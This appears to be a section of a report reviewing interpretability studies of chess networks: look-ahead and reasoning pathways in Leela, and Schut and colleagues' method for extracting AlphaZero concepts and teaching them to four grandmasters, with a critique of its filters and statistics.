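In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that some calculation happens in the network as well as in the search. So far this report has treated the network only as a source of knowledge. They studied a newer version of Leela that uses a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They switched off the external search, so the network had to choose its move in a single pass. It still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

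The transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. Researchers can therefore look for where on the board the network stores information about future moves. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should contain information about the rook's move while the network is still choosing the knight's move.

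Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles. They removed the ones that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since these probably don't need look-ahead, and the ones that Leela itself got wrong. This left 22,500 puzzles.

For each puzzle they made a second board with one small change that affects the best move. Using a technique called activation patching, they ran the network on the original board but replaced the activations on one square, at one layer, with those from the changed board. If the network's preference for the right move drops sharply, the activations on that square contained information the network needed.

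Jenner and colleagues found that patching the square where the player's *next* move will land, in layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Those 61 squares exclude the landing squares of the two moves and the square the researchers had altered.

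They also found that one attention head in the 12th layer often moves this information from the landing square of the future move to the landing square of the current one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Setting the head's connection between those two squares to zero cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and did more damage than removing its other 4,095 connections together.

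Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They tested whether these heads compute the consequences of the future move, such as the checkmate that the rook would give from h4. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the information leaving the landing square through the heads for the relevant piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

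A probe on Leela's network predicted the landing square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of this accuracy comes from what Leela learned.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along one line of play. They did not test whether it compares several lines, as a search would. They also chose positions where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. The network might rely on look-ahead much less in quiet positions.

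### Tracing a move through the whole network

Jenner and colleagues identified some of the parts involved in look-ahead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the computation from the board to the move in a stronger version of Leela, again without search. They trained sparse substitutes for the transformer's two main kinds of component, the attention heads and the blocks that process each square separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, each substitute represents what its component does with a small number of active features.

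Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently the features responded to the same thing. Features from the processing blocks averaged 4.15 and those from attention 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule in chess terms for some features and tested each rule on up to 1,000 of that feature's activations. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

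| What the feature appears to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple features match their rules almost perfectly, while the tactical ones match less well and miss most of the relevant cases. Lin and colleagues explain the low recall by "feature splitting", in which several narrow features each cover part of what a person would consider one category. A feature that is active for only a tenth of queen threats might mark a distinction that players don't make, or it might be an arbitrary subset of a familiar category. Comparing features with the rules can't show which is true, because people wrote the rules using concepts they already had.

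To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove one feature at a time and measure the change in the move's probability. They keep the features that matter, then remove each again to see how the later ones change. If removing an early feature lowers a later one from 4 to 3, for example, the effect is −25%. The result is a graph of features leading from the position to the move, which they call a reasoning pathway.

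Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. In the pathway for the checkmate, attention carries information about White's bishop on d3, which the mate depends on. The pathway also accounts for the squares that Black's rook on f7 defends. Lin and colleagues trace the low probability of the checkmate to features that give too much weight to defensive considerations around the pawn on g2. Interventions on those features supported this explanation.

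They also report that the pathways for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. This partly answers the question Jenner and colleagues left open, since the network evidently processes several moves at once. But a search also compares the lines that follow from those moves, which this finding does not show the network doing.

### Stored concepts and internal calculation

None of these studies gives a percentage for how much of the network's strength comes from stored concepts and how much from calculation, and it isn't obvious that one exists. The heads that follow knights and rooks contain learned knowledge about how pieces move, and the network uses that knowledge to calculate. Leela's transformer also learned from the results of an earlier version's search. It may have learned some general judgement as well as a compact way of doing a little of the search itself.

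The evidence shows that the network uses both stored impressions and calculation. In difficult tactical puzzles, damaging its representation of a future move often ruins its choice of the present one, so stored impressions of the current board can't explain all of its strength. But its calculation is limited, because it missed a checkmate that a program would find immediately by trying each legal move and applying the rules. Jenner and colleagues also kept only 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. A slow regrouping of pieces, like the queen move to c1, is a very different kind of decision from solving those puzzles, and a general concept seems most likely to help there.

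New concepts are harder to find if AlphaZero's network looks ahead, as McGrath and colleagues suspected from its handling of queen captures. Schut and colleagues set computing power aside, but the network's activations would then contain some results of calculation too. A vector might separate the preferred line from the rejected ones because it detects that a rook will soon reach h4, and a grandmaster who learned this would learn only the answer to one puzzle.

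A vector could also just track the network's evaluation. The search prefers lines that lead to high-value positions, so a direction that measures value would often satisfy the constraints without representing any particular reason for the preference. Such a direction is plausible, because Lin and colleagues found a feature in Leela that is active across the whole board when the network rates a position very highly. Preferring sparse vectors would not rule it out, and neither would adding more contrasts of the same kind, because the preferred line would usually have the higher value in those too.

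## Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues filter them in stages. They look for vectors only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. They keep the vectors that a weaker network can learn from examples, and then, of those, only the ones that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

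### Positions where two versions disagree

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of it that differ in strength by 75 Elo points. They went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two versions' policies ranked different moves first. In the preprint, they report 3,974 such positions from 1,308 games, or about three per game.

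A gap of 75 points is small. Under the standard Elo formula, with a draw counting as half a point, the stronger version should score this much per game on average:

1 / (1 + 10^(−75/400)) ≈ 0.61

(The preprint gives 0.68, which would need a gap of about 130 points.) The small gap is useful because the two versions have learned mostly the same things, so their disagreements point to what changed between them. Schut and colleagues compare this to contrastive decoding, which improves a language model's text by favouring words that are much more likely under a strong model than under a weak one.

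A disagreement doesn't always reflect an improvement, because a single training run could switch between two equally good moves, just as separate runs came to prefer different replies in the Ruy Lopez. The rule that excludes lines with similar values and visit counts should remove many of these cases.

The bigger problem is that this filter misses concepts both versions have learned, because shared concepts don't cause disagreements. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish less than halfway through its 2017 training run, so it had plenty of time to learn superhuman concepts that two late versions would share. A concept learned late also isn't necessarily new to people. Schut and colleagues claim only that the filter selects complex concepts, and they test for novelty later.

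### Teaching a weaker network

The teachability test requires positions that exemplify each concept. Schut and colleagues call these positions prototypes. They find them by running AlphaZero's search from many positions and comparing the preferred line with a rejected one. A position is a prototype if the concept vector scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every depth. They randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set.

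The student has to understand chess without knowing the concept, so they use an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, meaning a copy of the network saved during training. The full network is the teacher. To estimate what a checkpoint already knows, they count how often the two networks agree on the best move:

overlap = (test prototypes where student and teacher have the same top move) / (all test prototypes)

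They choose as the student the latest checkpoint whose overlap with the teacher is below 0.2. With 50 test prototypes, for example, the student could agree with the teacher on at most nine.

They then train the student to match the teacher's policy on the training prototypes, by making this quantity small:

loss = Σₓ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)), where KL(πₜ, πₛ) = Σₐ πₜ(a) log(πₜ(a) / πₛ(a))

Here πₜ(a) and πₛ(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to move a. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when the student gives low probability to moves that the teacher gives high probability. Suppose the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.63. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence falls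 to about 0.03, and both networks give the first move the highest probability. After training, the researchers measure the overlap again on the test prototypes, which were not used to train the student.

A weak student might improve by learning from a stronger player on any positions. To control for this, Schut and colleagues trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They used these games because AlphaZero plays better than humans and because the positions resemble the network's usual training data.

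In the results Schut and colleagues show, the student is a checkpoint taken after 16,000 training iterations. It learned to play unseen prototypes of a concept faster when it trained on other prototypes of that concept than on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. They also state that using a random vector in place of the concept would lead to no improvement.

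The control helps address the worry that the search method might find a vector that only tracks the network's evaluation. The preferred line has the higher value in most positions, so nearly every position would be a prototype of such a vector. Training on its prototypes should then be much like training on random positions, so the vector would show no advantage over the control. A vector that fits only a single position should fail too, because learning that position wouldn't help with others.

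### What the student's improvement means

The student trained on prototypes improved more than the student trained on random positions, even when both were tested on *random* positions. This slightly weakens the claim that it learned a specific concept. Prototypes may just be better teaching material, perhaps because they contain clearer plans. Isolating the concept would require measuring how much more the student improves on the concept's own prototypes than on other positions, and testing whether training on a different concept's prototypes works just as well. The comparison with a random vector partly addresses this concern, since it shows that selecting positions by an arbitrary direction is not enough.

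The student may also have been weak enough to learn some ordinary chess from the prototypes. In McGrath and colleagues' study, Kramnik thought that AlphaZero evaluated material only crudely at 16,000 training steps, and the student in the teaching experiment may have been about as weak. It might choose a different move from the teacher on a prototype because it lacks an advanced concept, or because its move would lose a piece.

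A network also learns differently from a person. The student has the same design as the teacher and has had the early part of the same kind of training, so it may need only a small adjustment to represent the same things. It also receives the teacher's probability for every move and sees each prototype many times, whereas a grandmaster gets a few puzzles and AlphaZero's lines. But a grandmaster can connect a new idea to years of study, and might grasp from one example something the student misses after 50 passes.

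In the preprint, Schut and colleagues concede that teaching an AI agent "may be inherently different from teaching humans". Passing the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to be able to learn the concept. Passing does show that the prototypes share something that helps with new cases, so the test is worth running before asking for a grandmaster's time.

### What the 97.6% counts

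Schut and colleagues select as the student the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2, "resulting in 97.6% of the concepts being filtered out". Because they tie the figure to this selection rule, it isn't necessarily the share of concepts that the student failed to learn. They don't state a minimum improvement that a concept had to produce.

On a literal reading, most of the discarded concepts had no suitable student, because every available checkpoint already agreed with the teacher on at least a fifth of the prototypes. Those concepts would not have been new enough for the network, so the figure would not measure how hard they are to teach.

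But that reading can't be complete, because a network with random weights would rarely agree with the teacher's top move and so would qualify as a student for almost any concept. Either the researchers considered only checkpoints that already played reasonable chess, which would fit their requirement that the student understand the game, or the 97.6% includes concepts that failed at a later step. They also refer to the concepts left after "teachability-based filtering", which suggests that the figure covers the whole stage. It is safest to say only that 2.4% of the concepts survived this stage, since the published figure doesn't separate the reasons the others were removed.

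### Do AlphaZero's games contain more than human games?

To test whether a concept is new, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They took 17,184 positions from each set and recorded the network's activations. This gave two tables for each layer, with one row per position and one column per activation.

They first compared the ranks of these tables. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build every row. If a layer had three activations but the third was always the sum of the other two, the rank would be at most 2. They treated the rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts in the games. They used more positions than any layer has activations so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

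| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than human games, by about 5% at layer 19 and about 3% at layer 23, which belongs to the policy. Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in these two layers. They argue that the higher rank isn't just a result of AlphaZero's games being longer and possibly containing more varied positions, because that would also raise the rank of the raw input, which is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

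This answer is weaker than it looks, because two sets of positions can have the same input rank even when one contains combinations that the other lacks. Suppose the input has two numbers, one for whether a rook is on a certain square and one for whether a pawn is on another. One set of games contains the positions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second set contains those and (1, 1). Both have rank 2. Now suppose a layer adds a third activation that is 1 only when both pieces are present. The first set becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still has rank 2. The second also includes (1, 1, 1), so its rank is 3. The network's knowledge is the same in both cases, and the ranks differ only because the second set contains a combination that the first doesn't.

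The input rank may also be close to its maximum. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting the colours separately, and 64 squares. Pawns never stand on the first or last row, which leaves 736 possible pairings of piece and square. Ranks of 730 and 728 are so close to 736 that almost any large collection of games might give similar ones.

The ranks also don't measure how much the two sets of directions overlap. At layer 19 the two ranks add up to 16,126, less than the 16,384 dimensions available, so they don't rule out the sets having no direction in common. The sets surely share many directions, since all the positions are chess positions, but human games could also contain some that AlphaZero's games lack. Comparing two collections of human games, perhaps from different eras, would help show whether a difference of 412 is unusual.

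### The novelty score

The rank comparison concerns whole collections of games. To judge a single concept, Schut and colleagues ask how well its vector can be rebuilt from each collection. They apply singular value decomposition to each table of activations, which finds perpendicular directions that span the activations and orders them from the most prominent to the least. (They take these directions from the columns of U in the decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ. With one position per row, those columns have an entry for each position, not for each activation, so they presumably mean the columns of V.)

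Let h₁, h₂, … be the directions for human games and a₁, a₂, … those for AlphaZero's. The novelty score of a concept vector v, using the first k directions of each, is:

novelty(k) = min over β of ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The first term is the error left after the best possible reconstruction of v from human games, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that v can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games. Both terms use the same number of directions, k, because AlphaZero's games have more directions at layer 19, and using all of them would favour AlphaZero. The researchers calculate the score for various values of k and accept a concept only if the score is positive for all of them.

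For example, suppose a layer has three activations. In human games, the most prominent direction is the first activation, followed by the second. In AlphaZero's games, it is the third, followed by the first. With k = 1, the direction from human games can reproduce only the first number of a vector, and the direction from AlphaZero's games only the third. For the vector (2, 1, 3), the errors are 1² + 3² = 10 for human games and 2² + 1² = 5 for AlphaZero's, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5. With k = 2, the errors are 9 and 1, so the score is 8.

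| Concept vector | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 10 − 5 = 5 | 9 − 1 = 8 | Accepted |
| (3, 1, 2) | 5 − 10 = −5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Rejected |
| (3, 2, 1) | 5 − 13 = −8 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Rejected |

The second vector fails because it has to pass for every k, and AlphaZero's games rebuild it better only at larger k. Schut and colleagues plot the scores of 120 real concepts from layer 19. Overall, the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test.

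In the toy example, the third activation could be absent from human games or only less prominent there than the other two. The scores for these two cases would differ only at k = 3. A positive score at a smaller k can therefore mean that AlphaZero uses a concept more often than people do. In the abstract on the research group's website, Schut and colleagues define novelty as whether a concept contains "information not present in human chess games", which is a stronger claim than such a score can support.

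The comparison may also favour AlphaZero because the researchers found the vectors in positions from its games, which would probably rebuild them somewhat better. A good control would be to run the whole search on positions from human games and score the resulting vectors in the same way. If most of those vectors also passed, the filter would be detecting where a vector came from and not whether it is new.

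### Positions are not minds

AlphaZero's network produced the activations for both collections. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the comparison as "through the lens of the AZ network". The human side of the score therefore reflects how AlphaZero represents positions that grandmasters reached, which may be very different from how the grandmasters thought about them.

This can cause errors in both directions. Two grandmasters might reach a position that illustrates one of AlphaZero's ideas without noticing the idea. The network would still represent it, so it would count as part of the human games, and the filter could reject a concept that nobody knows. The filter could also accept a concept as new when people know it but seldom play it. A grandmaster may see a queen sacrifice in analysis but avoid it in a game because the follow-up is too risky with little time on the clock.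 Opponents also prevent ideas they see coming. The sacrifice would then be rare or missing in the games even though strong players know it.

Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the preprint, suggests that people often already know the concept in question. Schut and colleagues expect any complex new concept to be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material or exploiting a long-term weakness, but argue that it can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. They add that any description in words would sound familiar, because existing words carry existing ideas. They chose a numerical score partly to avoid subjective judgements of novelty.

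The score does avoid them, but it can show only that a direction is more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in a sample of grandmaster games. Finding out whether players already have the concept requires testing players, for example by asking them to identify the idea behind a set of prototypes before any teaching.

### The concepts that nobody was shown

Out of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter. Before the study, Schut and colleagues also filtered the prototypes, using a checkpoint from 512,000 training steps and a check on the value, and removed trivial positions by hand. The four grandmasters saw prototypes of 13 concepts between them.

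This selection makes sense if the aim is to show that people can learn *something* from AlphaZero's network, because a few successes are enough for that. But it's a poor basis for estimating how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters were tested only on concepts that an artificial player had already learned from examples.

Suppose people could learn 60% of the concepts that survive every filter. The survivors make up about 1.75% of all the vectors, so people would have shown that they could learn about 1% of the total. The experiment would be compatible with an overall figure anywhere from about 1%, if people could learn none of the discarded vectors, to about 99%, if they could learn all of them.

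The discarded vectors are probably a mixture. Some probably represent no concept, since the constraints can have a solution whatever the positions are. Others probably represent basic ideas that the early checkpoints already had. But some could represent real concepts that are useful to AlphaZero and too intricate to pass on through examples. These matter most to whether people can learn what a machine has learned, but the procedure is designed to remove them. The definition of a concept already excludes them, because it requires that one agent can pass the concept on to another.

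Selection can also let weak candidates through, because when researchers try many vectors, a few will do well on a set of test prototypes by luck. Testing the selected vectors again on fresh prototypes, with a new student, would show how many generalise.

Researchers could check whether the teachability test predicts what people can learn by mixing in prototypes from a random sample of the discarded vectors, without telling the players which were which. If grandmasters did equally well on both kinds, the network student would be a poor predictor of human learning. However, some of the world's best players would have to spend hours on puzzles that may have nothing in common.

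## Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues took 13 of the concepts that survived their filters to four top grandmasters. Lichess' post about the preprint names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik and Gukesh have won the classical world championship (Gukesh in December 2024, more than a year after the preprint appeared), Hou the women's world championship, and Vachier-Lagrave the world championship in blitz, a very fast form of the game. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero well, since he had co-written the earlier study that probed its network for human concepts.

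To protect the players' privacy, the researchers number them from 1 to 4 and don't reveal whose score is whose.

### The three phases

The players worked on puzzles. Each puzzle was a prototype of a concept, and its solution was the move that AlphaZero chose.

In phase 1, the players tried to solve a set of puzzles without help. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, which Lichess describes as a main line and a few relevant variations. In phase 3, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random. They never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. In every phase, they asked the players to write down their thoughts.

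Schut and colleagues kept the teaching this simple because a written explanation could be wrong, and a failure to learn might then be due to the explanation. Chess coaches also commonly teach a theme by setting puzzles on it.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, or 12 to 16 puzzles per phase. The researchers put the total at 36 to 48 puzzles per player. That seems to count the phase 1 puzzles twice, because phase 2 repeated them, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. No two players worked on the same concept, because the researchers couldn't predict which concepts people would be able to learn and preferred to try many of them once.

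The preprint gives the scores as percentages and the journal article gives them as counts. The totals in the last row are simple addition.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

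The journal article gives the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15. This is probably a misprint for 7 of 16, which fits both the preprint's 44% and the 6-point improvement that the article reports. If 15 is correct, the total is 24 of 51, or 47%.

### What so few puzzles can show

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before, which is very weak evidence of learning. The first player's result is the hardest to explain by luck. If this player learned nothing and could have solved exactly five of the 24 puzzles all along, a random division of the puzzles would put all five in phase 3 only about 2% of the time. The same calculation gives higher probabilities for the other three players.

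The players' combined share of puzzles solved rose by about 21 percentage points. If the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 39 points. They aren't independent, because each player gave many answers and puzzles on the same concept are related, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The data therefore favour a real improvement but leave its size very uncertain.

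Schut and colleagues are more confident. They report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The average is right (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error doesn't fit their other numbers. They report that scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The most even set of changes that fits is five rises of two puzzles, three rises of one, three zeros and two falls of one, which still has a standard error of about 0.3. That puts the average improvement less than three standard errors above zero, compared with seven using the published figure. It still passes the usual test of significance, but not by much.

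The researchers also conclude from the eight improvements that people could learn most of the concepts, but four puzzles before and four after are too few to support this. The table compares their result with what chance would produce in two simple cases, treating all puzzles as equally hard. In the first, players learn every concept equally well, and their probability of solving a puzzle rises from 25% to 47%. In the second, nobody learns anything, and the probability stays at 36%.

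| | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected if players learned every concept equally well | 8.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Expected if players learned nothing | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The numbers are almost exactly what we would expect if the players had learned all 13 concepts to the same modest degree. They would also fit a mixture, where the players learned some concepts well and others not at all. So the players may not have learned a concept just because its score rose, and a concept whose score didn't rise may still be learnable.

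### The bishop move and the queen sacrifice

Schut and colleagues describe in detail one concept for which a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. They illustrate it with two puzzles from phase 1 that the grandmaster got wrong.

In one of them, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, where it puts pressure on a black knight. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

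This loses no time, because Black has used a move too. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with the same side to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6. Black's king is about to shelter behind that pawn, and the pawn's advance weakens the shelter.

A few moves later, in AlphaZero's main line, Black moves a knight and uncovers an attack on White's queen. White ignores the attack and captures the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes a bishop in return. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points and a knight and bishop together are worth six, so White has made a bad trade, even with the extra pawn it won along the way. Players usually sacrifice a queen because they can see an immediate gain, such as checkmate. Here White gets no immediate gain and continues bringing out its other pieces.

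The pawn on h6 decides whether this works. Schut and colleagues report that White is better with the pawn there and lost without it.

In the other puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. White eventually pushes a pawn from beside its king to b4, where Black's queen can take it and give check. Most players would hesitate to give away a pawn and expose their king at the same time. In return, White gains space and opens the position when Black is badly placed for it. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but thought the idea of preparing the pawn push was "not natural".

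The researchers' best description of the concept shared by the two puzzles is that it uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving where the pieces stand. They admit that it's not clear exactly what makes this a single concept. A reader of the Lichess post, who had been hoping for an idea that makes sense as soon as you see it, also couldn't see how the queen move was related to the bishop move. The blogger answered that the concept was a kind of mixture of easier ones.

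The improvement from 0 to 2 is also weak evidence on its own. If the grandmaster could always have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles, a random division would put both in phase 3 about 21% of the time.

### Space over material

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also discuss a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, in which AlphaZero values space over material. They leave this example out of the main text of the journal article.

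Material is the pieces and pawns a player has, and space is the area of the board they control. A player with more space can move pieces easily from one side to the other, while the opponent's pieces get in each other's way. Sometimes a player can gain space by giving up a pawn. Being a pawn down is a definite disadvantage, and it could decide the game many moves later if the pieces are traded. The benefit of the extra space is harder to measure, because a cramped position may take a long time to become a losing one and the opponent may find a way to free it.

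Strong players already know about giving up a pawn for space, and many standard openings involve it. They would have to learn from AlphaZero how much space is worth a pawn in a given type of position. Four examples might not be enough to teach this, because a judgement about space depends on the whole board, and one example where the sacrifice works doesn't show how much less space would have made it fail. In the bishop puzzle, by contrast, a player can compare two positions that differ by one pawn and see that the plan works in only one.

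This explanation is a guess, and with only four puzzles per phase, the result may be due to chance. The concept had already passed the test with the student network. If the grandmaster really couldn't learn it, a network's success is not enough to predict a person's, but we would need many more puzzles to know.

### New priorities among old concepts

Every element of these examples is familiar. Players provoke pawn weaknesses, sacrifice queens, open lines and fight for space all the time. Schut and colleagues accept this, but conjecture that people and AlphaZero have different expectations, or "prior biases", about which concepts are relevant, how important each one is and how they combine. For example, AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

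The researchers suggest a second difference, in the players' goals. AlphaZero's training rewards the best result against an opponent as strong as itself. A grandmaster plays against a person who may be tired, short of time or weak in a certain kind of position. In a tournament, a slightly inferior move can be sensible if it is easy to follow up or unpleasant for the opponent. Some human habits that look like errors next to AlphaZero's choices could therefore be useful against people.

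The grandmasters' comments mostly fit the idea of new priorities. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one grandmaster called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot", even after seeing the solution. These are reactions to particular moves. Nobody reports that a player recognised the same idea in several puzzles, which would have been better evidence that the players had grasped a concept.

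If this reading is right, the players learned to apply concepts they already had in situations where they would normally not think of them, rather than learning a non-human concept in the strict sense. That could still be valuable, because much of what separates a grandmaster from a good amateur is knowing which of many familiar considerations matters in a given position.

A stronger reading is that AlphaZero may use a single condition to determine when a queen sacrifice or a pawn push of this kind is good, and that this condition might be a new concept with no human name. The players might then have learned part of it from the examples. The results don't rule this out, but nobody has stated the condition, and the scores would look the same if the players had learned only a few loose associations.

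### Was it calculation?

The Lichess blogger doubts that the grandmasters lacked the concepts. In his view, people often know a concept and notice it in a position, but reject the right move because they miss something in the variations. Weighing several ideas is also often harder than finding them. So when a grandmaster misses AlphaZero's move, it may be because AlphaZero calculates better.

The bishop puzzle supports him to some extent. A player who considers the move to g5 but doesn't see that White can let the queen go four moves later will miss AlphaZero's most striking reason for it. (There is a simpler reason too. The blogger points out that after the grandmaster's move, Black gets a good position by preparing to advance another pawn, to f5, and that this plan is less effective with the pawn on h6.)

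This is a strong objection to treating the low scores in phase 1 as proof that the concepts were unknown. It explains the improvement less well, because a world-class player will not become noticeably better at calculating by looking at 12 or 16 solutions. If the improvement is real, the solutions probably changed which moves the players calculated. The players would then have adjusted their own equivalent of AlphaZero's policy, which is close to what the researchers mean by different priors.

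### Learning a concept or learning to expect surprises

The players may have learned something much more general, though, which is that the right answer is rarely the obvious one. Any strong player would notice this after seeing a dozen solutions. In phase 3, that player could do better by setting aside the natural move and looking harder at strange ones, without having learned any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players should be harder to influence in this way than weaker players because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time.

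That point is reasonable but not conclusive. The same top players solved only a quarter of the puzzles in phase 1, presumably often because they chose more natural moves, so they had room to improve by becoming more adventurous. The researchers had no control group that practised on ordinary puzzles from AlphaZero's games, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts. The omission is surprising because they did include such a control for the student network.

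Differences in puzzle difficulty are a less serious problem. The researchers did not match the puzzles in phases 1 and 3 for difficulty, but they divided them at random, so a player was as likely to get a harder set the second time as an easier one. Unequal difficulty makes the results noisier, which the calculations above already partly allow for, but it doesn't bias them in one direction, as a general lesson about surprising moves would.

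The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. If a position has two good moves, a player who picks the other one gets no credit, and can improve in phase 3 by getting better at predicting which one AlphaZero plays. The researchers tried to avoid such positions when they filtered the prototypes, and in the bishop puzzle one move does appear to be better than the other. A better score would measure how much each answer worsens the player's expected result, as estimated by a strong chess program. It would detect progress in a player who went from terrible moves to nearly perfect ones without ever matching AlphaZero's.

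Schut and colleagues didn't measure whether the players remembered anything a month later or got better at chess. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, describes the result as showing that grandmasters "can improve their own play", which goes beyond what the researchers tested. Solving a puzzle is easier than using the same idea in a game, because nobody tells a player during a game that there is something to find. The scores also can't be extended to AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole, because so few vectors passed the filters.

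### How the claims changed

In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues say the human study shows that top experts can learn the concepts, and they describe the work as a first milestone in using AI to advance human knowledge. They are more careful in the abstract of the 2025 journal article, where they call the study "preliminary" and its result a "proof of concept", and mention its small scale. They report that all four players improved and take this to suggest that the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding".

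The data hadn't changed between the two versions, and the later wording suits them better. But the later version isn't consistently cautious. In the journal's short significance statement for general readers, Schut and colleagues still claim to show that machine-guided teaching "is possible at the highest human level". In the main text, they call the improvement statistically significant, then write near the end that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

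Little criticism of the human study has been published, and the Lichess post is the most detailed example. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a follow-up in which other players tried to learn the same concepts, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Part of the reason is that AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The researchers also keep the players' individual answers private, so nobody else can rescore them. But they did publish all the prototypes they used with the grandmasters, so anyone with access to strong players could run a new version of the teaching experiment without AlphaZero.

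### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful change would be to teach each player only some of the concepts and then test all of them. With four concepts, A, B, C and D, half of the players would study solutions for A and B, and the other half would study solutions for C and D. Everyone would then solve new puzzles on all four. Players who had learned the concepts should improve more on the two they studied, while those who had only learned to expect surprising moves should improve about equally on all four. Differences in difficulty between the concepts would cancel out, because each concept would be studied by one half of the players and not by the other.

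The original study could have used a small version of this design without giving the fourth grandmaster, who had four concepts, any extra puzzles. But players would have had to share concepts, and the researchers chose to try as many different concepts as possible.

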